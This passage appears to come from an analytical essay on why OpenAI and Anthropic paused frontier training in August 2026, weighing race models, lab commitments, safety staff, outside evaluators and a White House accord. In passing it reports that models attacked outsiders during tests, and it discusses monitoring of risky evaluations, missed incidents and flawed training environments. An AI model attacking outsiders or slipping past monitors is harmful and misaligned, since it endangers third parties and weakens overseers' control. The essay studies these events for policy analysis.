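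OpenAI has since asked California to change SB 53 so that developers must monitor frontier models during training and evaluation. A lab that already pays for monitoring gains if its rivals have to pay as well. But a lab would also make this request if it thought monitoring was necessary.

The effect of legal exposure is hard to predict, because a lab that fears lawsuits may disclose quickly to limit the harm or say little to avoid admissions. Meta blamed a contractor, which could reduce its liability but could also be accurate. Anthropic told the victims before it told the public, which would be surprising if it were trying to keep the incident quiet. However, Congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained in a letter of 2 September that Anthropic had not fully answered most of his questions or released its logs. One question was whether it could now confirm that there had been only three incidents.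 There turned out to be a fourth, so he was right to ask, but this also shows why a careful company might not have wanted to answer yet.

Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to list shares, so a planned listing cannot explain why OpenAI announced a pause in August while Anthropic argued against one. Some sceptics suspect that labs use such incidents as marketing, or as an excuse to slow down when they are about to miss revenue targets. The Decoder says this argument has some logic but "veers into conspiracy territory". OpenAI also launched three models in September, which makes it less likely that it was looking for an excuse to slow down.

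The size of a lab's lead may matter more, but outsiders could not see it clearly. OpenAI had GPT-6.1 Astra in development, while Anthropic had an internal model, which it called Model 2, that it had no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The strongest support for this explanation is that OpenAI withheld Astra when it already had a new flagship on sale.

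### Did competitors slow down together?

OpenAI and Anthropic almost certainly slowed some of their training during the same weeks of August, but OpenAI could not have been responding to Anthropic's training pause unless it had heard about it privately. Anthropic did not disclose the pause until 31 August, three days after OpenAI had restarted its largest run. The overlap resembles the joint pacing in some race models, but in those models each firm holds back as long as it sees the other doing so.

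A shared shock explains the overlap better. Within a few days, both labs learned that their models could attack outsiders during tests. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a greater danger can make slowing down worthwhile for a firm whatever its rival does. The model also allows one firm to pause alone. A firm that is ahead may race to a chosen distance beyond what safety knowledge can handle, then wait for either safety knowledge or its rival to catch up, while the firm behind keeps racing. Since the model is consistent with both joint and solitary pauses, we cannot use the events of August to test it without knowing who was ahead.

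The way the August pauses ended is better evidence, and it suggests that the two labs were repairing similar faults separately. OpenAI resumed when it thought its own safeguards were adequate, and Anthropic resumed most of its training after building a new monitor. Neither publicly made its restart depend on the other's actions. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters in August that it was important to "start building tools" for coordinating pacing between labs and countries, which suggests that such tools did not yet exist.

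### Commitments, safety staff and employees

The labs' earlier commitments explain their public positions in August quite well. OpenAI had promised to halt work on any model with Critical hacking ability, and on 7 August it concluded that Astra might have reached that level. It slowed work on the model, perhaps the first time a frontier lab had publicly done so over hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). In February, Anthropic had dropped its own unconditional promise to stop, and in August it argued that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary.

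The labs' commitments explain their actions less well. Anthropic paused some training without such a commitment, while OpenAI had one but continued smaller-scale training and said it would revise the framework. OpenAI has not given the dates of its two-week pause. If the pause began in July, right after the intrusion, the promise about Critical models cannot have triggered it, because nobody had yet classified Astra as Critical. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but in its 1 September account it said that the pause followed the incident and was meant to harden its training systems.

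The strength of a lab's safety leadership is a poor predictor of its caution here. OpenAI became more cautious after recently losing four people with senior roles in safety or ethics, whom Axios lists. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that even more researchers would have left without the pause. If he is right, the departures gave the remaining safety staff some bargaining power. A rational-actor account can include this too, by treating further departures as something the company wanted to avoid. Messages sent before the pause in which staff threatened to resign would support Freedman's claim much better than resignations alone.

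Reporting lines may have helped at OpenAI. Two months after the July reorganisation, Jain explained why her staff's tests had stopped a release. That fits OpenAI's argument for merging safety with research, although the company has not said who made the final decision.

In April, Anthropic's security team had enough authority to start a company-wide effort that took priority over research where necessary. But the effort missed tests run by outside partners. Anthropic monitored some risky evaluations as they ran, but for most it checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The team's authority did not help with a danger nobody had thought to look for. Human reviewers also dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms.

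In July, lab employees and other researchers signed an open letter calling for governments to help develop ways to pace frontier AI. By late September it had more than 1,300 signatures from computer scientists, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Many Anthropic employees signed, including some senior leaders. The signatures show that concern was widespread in the profession, but the letter called for coordination and did not ask any one employer to stop. It also can't easily explain the differences between labs, since it circulated across the industry.

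Its clearest effect was on vocabulary. By mid-August the frontier companies had all adopted the word "pacing", which Axios called a "more anodyne term". OpenAI used it for a pause in training. Anthropic used it both for putting safety before speed inside one company and for a verifiable agreement across the industry. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wrote that it meant labs having "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than a fixed delay. Institutional theorists would expect organisations to adopt the same language like this before they agree on what to do.

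### Evaluators inside the labs and the White House accord

In his September essay, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic on the same terms as employees. Altman soon made the same promise for OpenAI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details still needed work, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. The two promises were the closest the labs had come to a mutual commitment. A rational lab that wanted restraint would value such evaluators because they could reveal whether a rival was secretly racing. Altman might also have matched the promise because refusing would have looked bad.

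Outside evaluators have already proved useful. Anthropic found its fourth incident because it was preparing transcripts for METR, and METR and Redwood found flaws at OpenAI that the company then had to repair. But evaluators can only investigate and warn, and Amodei promised more than access for a single investigation. METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's incidents gives it wide access to transcripts and lets employees share confidential information with it, but the agreement expires after eight weeks unless both sides extend it.

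All four labs signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, along with xAI and Nvidia. Gan predicts that the accord will not slow the race and notes that it has no penalties. Its audits could still reduce the danger by making labs work harder on safety. In Gan's baseline, however, even requiring every lab to use 25% of its computing power for safety would lower the probability of catastrophe only from 75% to 53.6%, while a common rule on the pace of research would lower it much more.

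OpenAI restarted its frontier training two days after signing the accord. This is only weak evidence for Gan's prediction, since OpenAI had tied the restart to its own repairs. Anthropic's decision in November to postpone pretraining does little to contradict the prediction, because the accord did not require it and Amodei was still asking for a law to slow every lab. A better test would compare how often the signatories start large training runs in the year before and the year after the accord, using dates that outside evaluators have checked.
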